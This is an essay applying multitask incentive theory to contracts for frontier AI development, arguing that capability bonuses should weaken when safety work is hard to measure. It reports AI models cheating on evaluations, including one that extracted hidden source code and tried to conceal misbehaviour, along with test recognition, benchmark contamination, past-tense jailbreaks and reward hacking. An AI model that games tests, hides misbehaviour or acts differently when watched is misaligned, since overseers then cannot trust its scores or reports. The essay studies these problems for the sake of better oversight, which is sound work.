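# How strongly to reward an AI contractor when safety work is hard to measure

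## The problem of paying for work the buyer can only partly see

Incentive theory is the part of economics that studies how to pay for work the buyer cannot fully observe. Much of it concerns jobs in which some parts are easy to measure and others are hard. Someone who hires a builder can easily check whether the work finished on time, but by then the wiring is behind the plaster. A government that buys an advanced AI system from a private company is in a similar position. Tests measure fairly well what the system can do. The care the company took to make it safe is much harder to measure, though the government may value that care more than anything else it is paying for. The government therefore has to decide how strongly the company's pay should depend on what tests can measure.

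Suppose a public project hires a private developer to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, and the developer delivers it after eighteen months. Project staff can test the model on coding, mathematics and science, check whether it arrived on time and audit the invoices, but they cannot see what the developer did during those months. Halfway through training, an engineer may have noticed that the model behaved better whenever it seemed to be under test. The developer may then have spent a month finding out why, or it may have adjusted the training data until the odd behaviour stopped showing up. The project would happily have paid for the month of investigation, but it may receive the same scores and the same clean safety report either way, so it cannot tell whether the investigation took place.

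Economists call the paying party the *principal* and the party doing the work the *agent*. Here the principal is the buyer, a government or a joint international project, and the agent is the contractor, a private AI company. (The AI system, which people also call an agent, is the product.) In the story above, the buyer cannot see how much effort the contractor makes or what that effort goes into, a problem called *moral hazard*. Some of this is capability effort, which raises the model's measured performance. The rest is safety effort, which lowers the chance or size of harm from the model but often doesn't affect any measure.

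*Noise* is variation in a measure that does not come from the contractor's effort. It can come from a test that happens to resemble the training data, or from a late shipment of chips. The *power* of an incentive is how much the contractor's profit changes when measured performance or cost changes by one unit. A bonus of $10 million per point on a test is high-powered compared with a bonus of $100,000 per point, and a flat fee has no power.

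### Paying for one task

Suppose first that the contractor has only one job, to raise a test score. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, work with a simple pay rule, a fixed sum plus a rate times measured output. Writing β for the fixed sum, α for the rate and x for measured output:

pay = β + αx

A higher rate draws more effort. It also ties the contractor's income more tightly to luck, since noise moves x too, and a contractor that dislikes risk will want compensation for bearing it. The buyer ends up paying that compensation through a larger fixed sum. The best rate balances the extra effort against the cost of the extra risk:

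α = B′ / (1 + r C″ σ²)

B′ is the value to the buyer of one more unit of effort, r is the contractor's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and C″ is how quickly the contractor's cost of each additional unit of effort rises. The rate is lower when the measure is noisier or the contractor is more averse to risk.

In an invented example, each unit of effort is worth 1 to the buyer, and t units of effort cost the contractor t²/2. The contractor keeps working until one more unit costs as much as it pays, which here means t = α. The joint gain is then the value of the work, α, minus the cost of the effort, α²/2, minus the cost of the risk, rσ²α²/2. With no noise, the best rate is 1, which gives the contractor the full value of each extra unit, and the joint gain is 0.5. If rσ² equals 1, the best rate drops to 0.5 and the gain to 0.25. Keeping the rate at 1 would then reduce the joint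 gain to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as offering no reward and getting no work. If rσ² equals 4, the best rate is only 0.2. The fixed sum affects only how the buyer and the contractor divide the gain.

Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that straight-line pay is the best contract when the contractor can keep adjusting its effort and can see its results building up. They think the model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A contract for a frontier model would probably run longer, and some of the harm that safety effort prevents might come only after the last payment. So the formula is a decent guide to whether the rate should rise or fall, but not to its dollar amount.

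A more pressing doubt concerns r, because a very large company probably does not mind the risk on one contract much. If r is close to zero, the best rate is close to B′, which means paying the contractor nearly the full value of every extra point. If building an AI system were a single task, the advice to a public buyer would be to find good tests and reward the scores heavily.

### What a second task changes

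Holmström and Milgrom started from the fact that real employers mostly don't behave this way. They often pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output and their workers would respond to a bonus. The one-task theory could not explain this. Holmström and Milgrom explained it by pointing out that most jobs involve more than one task.

Holmström and Milgrom's leading illustration is the argument over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters reason, as in the one-task model, that teachers will work harder if higher scores earn them more. Opponents reply that teachers will neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the students' speaking and writing to drill the narrow basic skills that standardised tests cover, and that a flat wage would be better than a bonus on those skills alone. Rewarding scores can also lead teachers to cheat. Holmström and Milgrom note that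 in 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed answers to the statewide tests to students in her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.

Most of the effect occurs without cheating. A teacher has limited hours, and the bigger the bonus for tested skills, the more she gives up by spending an hour on untested ones. Two tasks are *substitutes* in effort when doing more of one makes it harder to do more of the other. With substitutes, a higher bonus on the tested skill still draws more work, but it also shifts the teacher's attention toward that skill. By assumption, the school has no measure of creative thinking, so it cannot correct for this by adding a bonus for it and can only lower the bonus on the tests.

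Holmström and Milgrom show more generally that the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the *other* activities competing for the same attention get harder to measure. Better capability tests therefore do not by themselves justify stronger rewards for capability, because the right strength also depends on how well the buyer can see the safety work. In an extreme case, where effort moves freely between the two tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one, the best reward rate for the measured task is zero. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, so the company's size is no longer an argument for strong rewards.

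Two assumptions carry much of the weight here, and a buyer could reasonably question both.

The example assumes that teachers do some of the untested teaching without a bonus for it. Holmström and Milgrom state this assumption openly and note that it matters a great deal when there are several tasks, though little when there is only one. A flat wage would not lead teachers to teach creative thinking if they had no wish to. Similarly, weakening the reward for capability helps safety only if the developer has its own reasons to do safety work, such as employees who care about it, a reputation to protect or a fear of lawsuits. If the developer has no such reasons, cutting the bonus gets the buyer less capability and no more safety.

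The argument for a lower rate on the tested skill also assumes that the tasks compete. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, the two are *complements*, and the rate on the tested skill should go up under the two-task version of the formula. In AI development, safety and capability work plausibly compete in some cases and complement each other in others. Training a model to follow instructions reliably may make it both safer and better at tests, while a slow investigation of a rare failure takes engineers and chips away from raising test scores. Which kind of safety work a project needs most is an empirical question, and the right reward for capability depends heavily on the answer.

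### Paying for cost

Buyers can also measure what the contractor spends, and government contracts are usually named for who bears that cost. Under a *cost-plus* contract, the buyer reimburses all allowed costs and adds a fee. Under a *fixed-price* contract, the buyer pays a set sum, and the contractor keeps any saving and bears any overrun. A *shared-cost* contract splits savings and overruns in a proportion the two sides agree on beforehand.

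Suppose both sides expect a training run to cost $1 billion and it costs $1.2 billion. Under a cost-plus contract the buyer pays the whole $200 million overrun, and under a fixed price the contractor does. If they share the overrun and the buyer's share is 60 percent, the buyer pays $120 million and the contractor $80 million. The power of the contractor's incentive to save is the amount it pays of each extra dollar, which is zero under cost-plus, 40 cents under the shared contract and a full dollar under a fixed price.

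Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts both have problems, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains. A contractor on cost-plus has no financial reason to economise. A fixed price gives it a strong one, but the buyer does not know how cheaply the contractor could do the job, and a price high enough for a high-cost company to accept leaves a low-cost company with a large profit. Economists call that profit an *information rent*, because the company earns it by knowing its own costs better than the buyer does. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out the best compromise in their cost-reimbursement model. A fixed price is also risky for a buyer that cares about things it cannot inspect, because skimping on them may be the easiest way for the contractor to save money.

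A contract's cost split and its reward for test scores are separate terms that are easily confused. A cost-plus contract can reimburse every dollar the contractor spends and still pay a very large bonus for capability, which gives the contractor's engineers a strong reason to chase higher test scores.

### Where the ideas come from

The management scholar Steven Kerr described this problem before it was treated mathematically. His 1975 essay, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", is about organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Kerr advised them to reward the behaviour they want. Boettger and Greer (1994), however, argued in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that modern organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that seems inconsistent can be a sensible way to do so. *On the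 folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticised accounting researchers who read Kerr's lesson as mainly about incentive pay, as though measuring and rewarding a behaviour were enough to produce it.

Kerr's remedy works best when somebody can measure B, and economists studied what to do when nobody can. Laffont and Tirole published their model of cost reimbursement in 1986. Holmström and Milgrom published their model of linear pay in 1987 and extended it to several tasks in 1991. The 1991 paper cites Laffont and Tirole for the finding that a concern for quality helps explain why governments use cost-plus contracts in procurement. Laffont and Tirole collected their results in a book in 1993. Tirole received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2014, ten years after Laffont's death, and Holmström shared the 2016 prize with Oliver Hart for work on contract theory.

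### Plans that would hire AI developers

None of these economists had AI companies in mind. The Intercept (2026), drawing on contract documents, described the Pentagon's existing prototyping agreements with four AI developers. But how companies are paid would matter most in a project to build the world's most capable AI system, and several published plans for such a project would have private companies do the work.

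The *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) is part of an annual report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. The report's first recommendation, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes it, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the commission meant systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. MeriTalk reported that the pace and scale of these contracts should fit the goal of American leadership in AGI. The commission offered no specific funding plans, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, and the recommendation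 doesn't set a fee or a rule for sharing cost. It stresses only speed, which a buyer can easily measure, so an official writing contracts from this text would be tempted to reward it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a more drastic arrangement, in which the American government takes direct control of AGI development. It suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Compulsion would ensure that a developer takes part, but it would not address moral hazard, because the company could still choose where to put its best engineers and might well be less inclined to do unpaid safety work than a willing contractor. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* goes further and predicts that the leading laboratories will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led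 project. The government would then be more like an employer than a customer, but it would still have to decide what to reward its staff for.

The most detailed plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), describes a coalition of democratic countries that would contract development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation. Intelsat is an apt model because a private company, COMSAT, managed it for its first 15 years (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). The note is unfinished, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Under the plan, choosing the developer would require a two-thirds majority. The project would own the resulting models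 and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, partly to make the work attractive to them.

That last point is the closest the plan comes to discussing pay. The note projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A 20% overrun would be $200 billion, which makes a pure fixed price hard to imagine, but the plan has no rule for who would bear the overrun. The draft treaty also defines a safe model partly as one that has gone through extensive testing "to minimize the risk of loss of control". A buyer could count the tests but could not see whether the developer had really looked for failures that the tests might miss.

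None of these proposals sets out fee terms, but Forethought's plan allows for another kind of strong reward. The member countries could vote to transfer the intellectual property, and the right to commercialise it, to a private company. A developer that expected such a vote would stand to earn far more from a model that customers wanted than from any fee, so it would have reason to favour capability even if the contract paid a flat sum.

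## List what the contractor does and how well each part can be measured

Before setting any reward, the buyer should list everything it wants the contractor to do, including tasks it doesn't know how to check. The right bonus for test scores depends on how well the buyer can observe the rest of the work, so leaving out the hard-to-measure tasks would make a large bonus look safer than it is.

The table below is a starting list for a frontier model. The ratings are rough judgements, and a buyer that knows its contractor well might change several of them.

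| Task | What the buyer can measure | Noise | How easily the contractor can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on public and private tests | Moderate: faulty questions, small test sets | Easily on public tests, less easily on private ones |
| Schedule | Delivery dates | Low: mostly late chips or power | Easily, by delivering an unfinished model on time |
| Cost | Audited invoices | Low for past spending, high for forecasts | Moderately, by charging shared staff and chips to the contract |
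| Safety testing | Number of tests and their results | High: behaviour in tests may differ from behaviour in use | Easily, by choosing gentle tests or training until warning signs disappear |
| Security | Results of hired break-in attempts | High: a failed attempt may only mean weak attackers | Moderately, by preparing for announced inspections |
| Safety research | Papers, staff, share of computing | High: the value of a finding may take years to appear | Easily, by relabelling other work |
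| Willingness to delay | Announced delays | Very high: few occasions and unclear reasons | Easily, by calling a late delivery a safety delay |

Noise and gaming need different remedies. Noise is mostly luck, so the buyer can average much of it out by running more tests. Gaming is a response to the reward, so it gets worse as the reward grows. A test score that is quite informative when no money depends on it can become much less so once each point earns the contractor $10 million.

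### Capability, dates and costs

Coding tests are among the best measures of capability, but they have had serious flaws. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real issues in open-source projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set was released, and developers routinely reported their scores when releasing new models.

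OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent. The most common fault was that the tests required a detail the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct fixes.

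That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. A model that had never seen the answers would probably struggle to score much above 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because it had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. If a buyer had paid by the point, the payment for the last few points might have mainly rewarded the contractor for having the answers in its training data, perhaps without anyone intending it.

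OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the advice. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed at least 10 broken tasks in every 100, since only 70 are sound. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

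The scoring rule can matter even more than the questions. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, and when it counted them as successes, it was more than 270. At an invented rate of $10 million per hour, the contractor's bonus would be $113 million if cheating counted as failure and over $2.7 billion if it counted as success.

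METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but it could also look at other test scores and the long-run trend, so it could still conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. A buyer could use the same kinds of evidence, and could also write private problems, replace them after each delivery and decide how to score cheating before the tests begin. People also tend to find the faults in capability tests, because they can reread the questions and the model's attempts. OpenAI notes that AI models now make this checking much cheaper. Such tests can probably show whether this year's model is much better than last year's, but the buyer shouldn't let a difference of a single point determine a bonus.

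Dates and invoices are even better measures. The main difficulty with cost is predicting it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the cost of developing the most advanced models has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. An auditor can establish what a training run cost far more reliably than anyone could have forecast it two years earlier.

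### Safety results are mostly judgements

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. One of these is alignment risk, roughly the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates this risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new worrying alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had also rated very low. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes the rating for Opus 5 as very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

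The assessed risk went up but the rating stayed at "very low," so a contract that paid for that rating would have paid the same amount before and after. The buyer also cannot tell from the rating whether the chance of a disaster went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 or to 1 in 200.

These may well be good judgements. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 rests its case on several claims, including experience with earlier models, the results of alignment tests and the model's inability to undermine those tests. An outside expert can learn a lot from examining such an argument. But the contractor writes it, so a bonus for a low rating would reward the contractor for being persuasive as well as careful.

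Nobody yet has a good number to replace the label. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. They give three reasons why tests before release fall short.

Many tests do not measure what they are meant to. For example, a model may find a shortcut through multiple-choice questions or deliberately do badly. Good test results also may not carry over to real use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, training models to sound warm and empathetic made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but barely changed their benchmark scores. Testers also can't anticipate every case. Other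 researchers got past safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

The contractor already has some of the information the buyer wants. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. A buyer could negotiate access to such records, but the contractor couldn't provide the probability that the model will cause serious harm, because it doesn't know that either.

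More testing does not fully solve this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that capability tests are almost universal but vary greatly in rigour, and it describes AI auditing as "developing but still immature". A requirement to run 500 safety tests would be easy to verify, but the contractor could meet it with tests it expected the model to pass.

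### Models can recognise tests

People who test frontier models have to worry that the models will behave better during a test than in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

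Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognize tests when asked, not whether they notice tests without prompting or behave differently when they do. They also found that recognition is hard to measure. The identity of the model that produced the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, and questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another.

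Findings on how test awareness affects behaviour are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download). It also notes that system cards typically count only suspicions that a model states in its written reasoning. Such counts miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside organisation that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model stated its awareness so often that the results were unreliable.

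This can leave the buyer unsure whether a rise or a fall in a measurement is good. METR saw cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol and learned from OpenAI of incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to escape detection rather than to behave better. A buyer therefore cannot safely pay for a fall in recorded misbehaviour.

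METR adds that ruling out the second explanation requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, so outside testing just before release cannot do it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on its confidential information. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight. A public buyer would want its evaluators to report to it without needing the contractor's approval.

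### Counting staff and chips

A buyer that cannot measure safety results might instead measure what goes into safety work, such as the number of safety staff or the share of computing they use. These are easy to count, but they do not show how carefully the work is done. In the earlier example, the month of investigation and the quick change to the training data would both use some of a safety engineer's time and some computing, so the buyer could not tell them apart by counting staff.

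The categories are also loose. Work on getting a model to follow instructions reliably might count as safety or as product development, so a contractor could reach a 20 percent safety target by reclassifying teams. Input measures are still useful for checking that a minimum is met. A company with two safety researchers and almost no computing for them is probably not doing much safety research. Above some low level, though, input measures are a poor guide to how well people used their time.

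Security is somewhat easier to judge. The buyer can hire specialists to try to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and see how far they get. A successful theft is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the security is good, because a hostile government might use a better team and spend a year trying.

Willingness to delay is probably the hardest item in the table to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, so a voluntary delay may be a sign of care. But the buyer sees only the delays that happen, not the occasions when someone should have stopped the work and nobody did. It also may not be able to tell a safety delay from an ordinary late delivery.

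### Waiting for accidents

The buyer could ignore tests and effort and look at whether anything goes wrong. Insurers do something like this with drivers, and it works because they have millions of drivers and many crashes.

Suppose that a careless contractor has a 4% chance of a serious incident each year and that proper care would cut this to 2%. Halving the risk would be a large achievement. The buyer wants to know which kind of contractor it has. It is willing to accept a 5% chance of mistaking a careless contractor for a careful one, and it wants an 80% chance of recognising a careful one. With the usual normal approximation, the number of contract-years it needs to observe is

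n = (1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98))² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 480

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for the 5% and 80% requirements. The terms under the square roots measure how much the number of incidents varies by chance in a single year, and the denominator is the square of the difference the buyer is trying to detect. Over 480 contract-years, careless contractors would have about 19 incidents and careful ones about 10, and the buyer would conclude that the contractors had been careful if it saw 12 or fewer. With five contractors observed at once, this would take 96 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant over that time, which is unrealistic for a technology that changes every few months.

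The buyer can learn very little from shorter records. A careful contractor has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without an incident, and a careless one has a 66% chance. After ten clean years, a buyer that first thought the two equally likely would be only 55% confident that its contractor was careful. Ruling out the 4% rate at the 5% level would take 74 years, even if the contractor never had an incident.

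A buyer can tell careful contractors from careless ones sooner by counting more frequent events, such as near misses. If careless contractors had a 40% yearly chance of a near miss and careful ones 20%, the same formula gives about 33 contract-years, or seven years with five contractors. But the contractor usually finds the near misses and decides whether to report them, so a bonus for having few would partly reward not looking for them. Near misses are very useful for learning what went wrong, and the buyer is more likely to hear about them if no payment depends on the number.

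### The contractor has the same problem with its product

The contractor can't specify everything it wants from the AI system either. It trains the system with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, but the rule captures only part of what the contractor wants. In this relationship, the contractor is the principal and the AI system does the work.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared reward functions to the incomplete contracts that economists and lawyers study. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps between the reward and the intended goal as routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. People cannot foresee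 every situation, and some of what they care about is too hard to describe or check.

They also apply Holmström and Milgrom's result to AI systems. A designer can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the car for making room for other drivers. The designer may then do better to reward quick arrival less strongly than they could, so that the weak and unreliable reward for considerate driving still has some effect. As with teachers, this argument holds only if the two tasks compete and there is some motive to do the unmeasured one, and a car has such a motive only if training supplies it.

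Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out a limit to the analogy. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because the law, her reputation and her conscience fill in what the contract left out. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on such outside norms. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly conceptual. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) mentions a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that used the principal-agent framework to study rewards that leave out some of what people want.

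Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the comparison into a theorem. They assume that the quality of a system's work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has a limited amount of effort (in practice, computation) to divide. Each dimension depends only on the effort that goes into it, and extra effort brings diminishing returns. The system then behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight:

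weight on an evaluated dimension = λr + (1 − λ)w

weight on an unevaluated dimension = (1 − λ)w

Here w is the dimension's true value to the designer, r is the reward it earns in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. The rest comes from having absorbed what the designer really wants. Wang and Huang prove that effort on unevaluated dimensions falls below the ideal level whenever λ is above zero.

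An invented example shows how much λ matters. A system divides one unit of effort between two equally valuable dimensions, only one of which is evaluated. Both w and r equal 1, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is an even split. If λ is 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the unevaluated dimension gets only 20 percent of the effort and total quality is 5 percent below the ideal. If λ is 0.9, the unevaluated dimension gets about 1 percent of the effort and total quality is 23 percent below the ideal.

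A fixed amount of effort forces the dimensions to compete, so the theorem partly assumes the conflict it derives. Wang and Huang accept that the effect is weaker when work on one dimension also improves another. They suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, which is hard if the system can tell when it is being evaluated. They list experimental tests of their predictions as future work.

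Their result about tools is less convincing. Tools can go wrong in combination, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A team that can evaluate five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls toward zero if spending on evaluation grows too slowly. They also claim that the distortion therefore grows without bound, but their proof does not establish this. In the square-root example with λ at 0.5 and every dimension equally valuable, the loss rises from about 1 percent with 10 tools to 3.5 percent with 100, then falls to 0.5 percent with 1,000. When the team evaluates only a tiny share of the dimensions, almost all of them have the same reduced weight, so the system divides its effort nearly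 as the designer would like. The argument for paying teachers a flat wage is similar.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start to weaken the evaluation itself, but they say they have not proved it.

An AI system needs no wage or compensation for risk, so the only reason to weaken its rewards is to change how it divides its effort. A developer can also try to change the system's goals through training, which a public buyer can hardly do to a company. Still, problems with the contractor's rewards and the system's rewards can make each other worse. If the buyer pays a large bonus for a coding test, the contractor has reason to train the system heavily on similar tests, and the system may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Something similar can happen with a safety test. For every measure in the table, the buyer should ask whether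 the contractor also trains the system on it. If so, a good score may show only that the system has learned to pass that test.

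## Set the reward for capability: the Holmström and Milgrom model

Once the buyer has listed the tasks, it can choose how strongly to reward capability. The one-task formula weighs extra effort against extra risk. A contractor with two tasks also divides its engineers and chips between them, so the best rate depends on how a bonus for one task affects effort on the other. Holmström and Milgrom solved this problem for any number of tasks, but two are enough to show how the solution works. Here, the buyer can measure capability with some noise but cannot measure safety at all.

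### The model

The contractor chooses an amount of capability effort, t1, and an amount of safety effort, t2. Together they cost it C(t1, t2). For a company, this cost is mostly the other work its engineers and chips could have done, minus anything it gains from the effort for reasons outside the contract. The buyer gets a benefit B(t1, t2), which it may never observe directly. What it does observe is a test score:

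x = t1 + ε

Here ε is noise that averages zero and has variance σ². Pay is β + αx, as in the one-task model, so the contractor expects to receive β + αt1. Its compensation for bearing the noise, called the *risk premium*, is ½rσ²α². The contract is therefore worth

β + αt1 − C(t1, t2) − ½rσ²α²

to the contractor, while the buyer expects to gain B − β − αt1. When we add the two, the payments cancel and leave the joint surplus:

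S = B − C − ½rσ²α²

β only divides this surplus, so even a buyer that cares only about its own share should choose the rate that maximizes S.

For a very large company r may be close to zero, which would make the last term negligible, but Holmström and Milgrom point out that manipulation of the measure can take its place. Suppose the contractor can add s points to its score without improving the model, at a cost of s²/(2k), where k is larger when gaming is easier. It will game the test until s = kα, which wastes ½kα². This has the same form as the risk premium, with k in place of rσ². So rσ² in the formula can stand for risk, gaming or the sum of the two.

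### Deriving the best rate

The contractor increases each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it pays. Capability pays α and safety pays nothing. Writing C1 and C2 for the cost of one more unit of each:

C1 = α and C2 = 0

If the buyer raises α a little, the contractor does more capability work. Each added unit changes C2, the cost of the next unit of safety work, by C12. If C12 is positive, that cost rises, and the contractor cuts back on safety work until C2 is zero again. C22 is the rate at which C2 rises with safety effort, so the contractor gives up C12/C22 units of safety effort for each unit of capability effort it adds.

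This adjustment also makes the contractor more responsive to the bonus, because dropping some safety work frees people for capability work. To get one more unit of capability effort, the buyer must raise α by C11 − C12²/C22, where C11 is the rate at which the marginal cost of capability effort rises as that effort increases.

At the best rate, a small further increase adds nothing to the surplus. One more unit of capability effort is worth B1 to the buyer and costs the contractor α. The lost safety effort is worth B2 per unit to the buyer, and the contractor saves nothing by dropping it, since C2 is zero. The risk premium grows by rσ²α times the increase in α. Setting the net gain equal to the extra risk gives

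B1 − α − B2·C12/C22 = rσ²α(C11 − C12²/C22)

and solving for α gives

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)]

The numerator is the value of one more unit of capability effort, minus the value of the safety effort it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate when the measure is noisy or easy to game, and lowers it more when the contractor responds weakly to money. Holmström's (2018) Nobel lecture slides identify the contractor's responsiveness to money as the key factor that raises the best rate in the one-task model. With two tasks, responsiveness is more complicated, since a contractor may respond strongly to a capability bonus because it has safety work to drop.

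Some scanned copies of the Holmström and Milgrom paper are missing the square on C12 in the formula's denominator. Without it, the formula gives wrong answers whenever the two tasks interact, unless the numerator is zero.

The formula includes the interaction between capability and safety work in the contractor's costs, but has no separate term for the buyer's gain from having both. A larger capability bonus therefore makes sense if capability work makes safety work easier for the contractor. People often call safety and capability complements for a different reason, which is that a powerful model is worth much more if it is also safe. That may be true, and it would affect how highly the buyer values each unit of safety effort, but it doesn't justify a larger capability bonus.

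### A worked example

Take the cost function

C = ½t1² + ½t2² + g·t1·t2 − t1 − t2

and let the buyer's benefit be t1 + 2·t2, so that a unit of safety effort is worth twice as much as a unit of capability effort. Let rσ² be 0.5. The number g is C12, the interaction between the tasks. They are substitutes if g is positive and complements if it is negative. The last two terms are the contractor's own reasons for doing the work. With g at zero and a flat fee, it would do one unit of each.

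The formula becomes

α = (1 − 2g) / [1 + 0.5(1 − g²)]

and the contractor's efforts are

t1 = (1 − g + α) / (1 − g²) and t2 = (1 − g − gα) / (1 − g²)

A buyer that ignored the interaction would use the one-task formula and set α at 1/1.5, or 0.67, for every value of g. The table compares the best rate with this mistaken rate and with a flat fee.

| g | Best rate | Capability effort | Safety effort | Surplus at best rate | Surplus at 0.67 | Surplus with flat fee |
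|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (complements) | 1.45 | 3.94 | 2.97 | 9.94 | 9.37 | 8.00 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.26 | 2.67 |

(The surplus is larger in the upper rows mainly because complementary work is cheaper. The buyer does not choose g, so the useful comparisons are along each row.)

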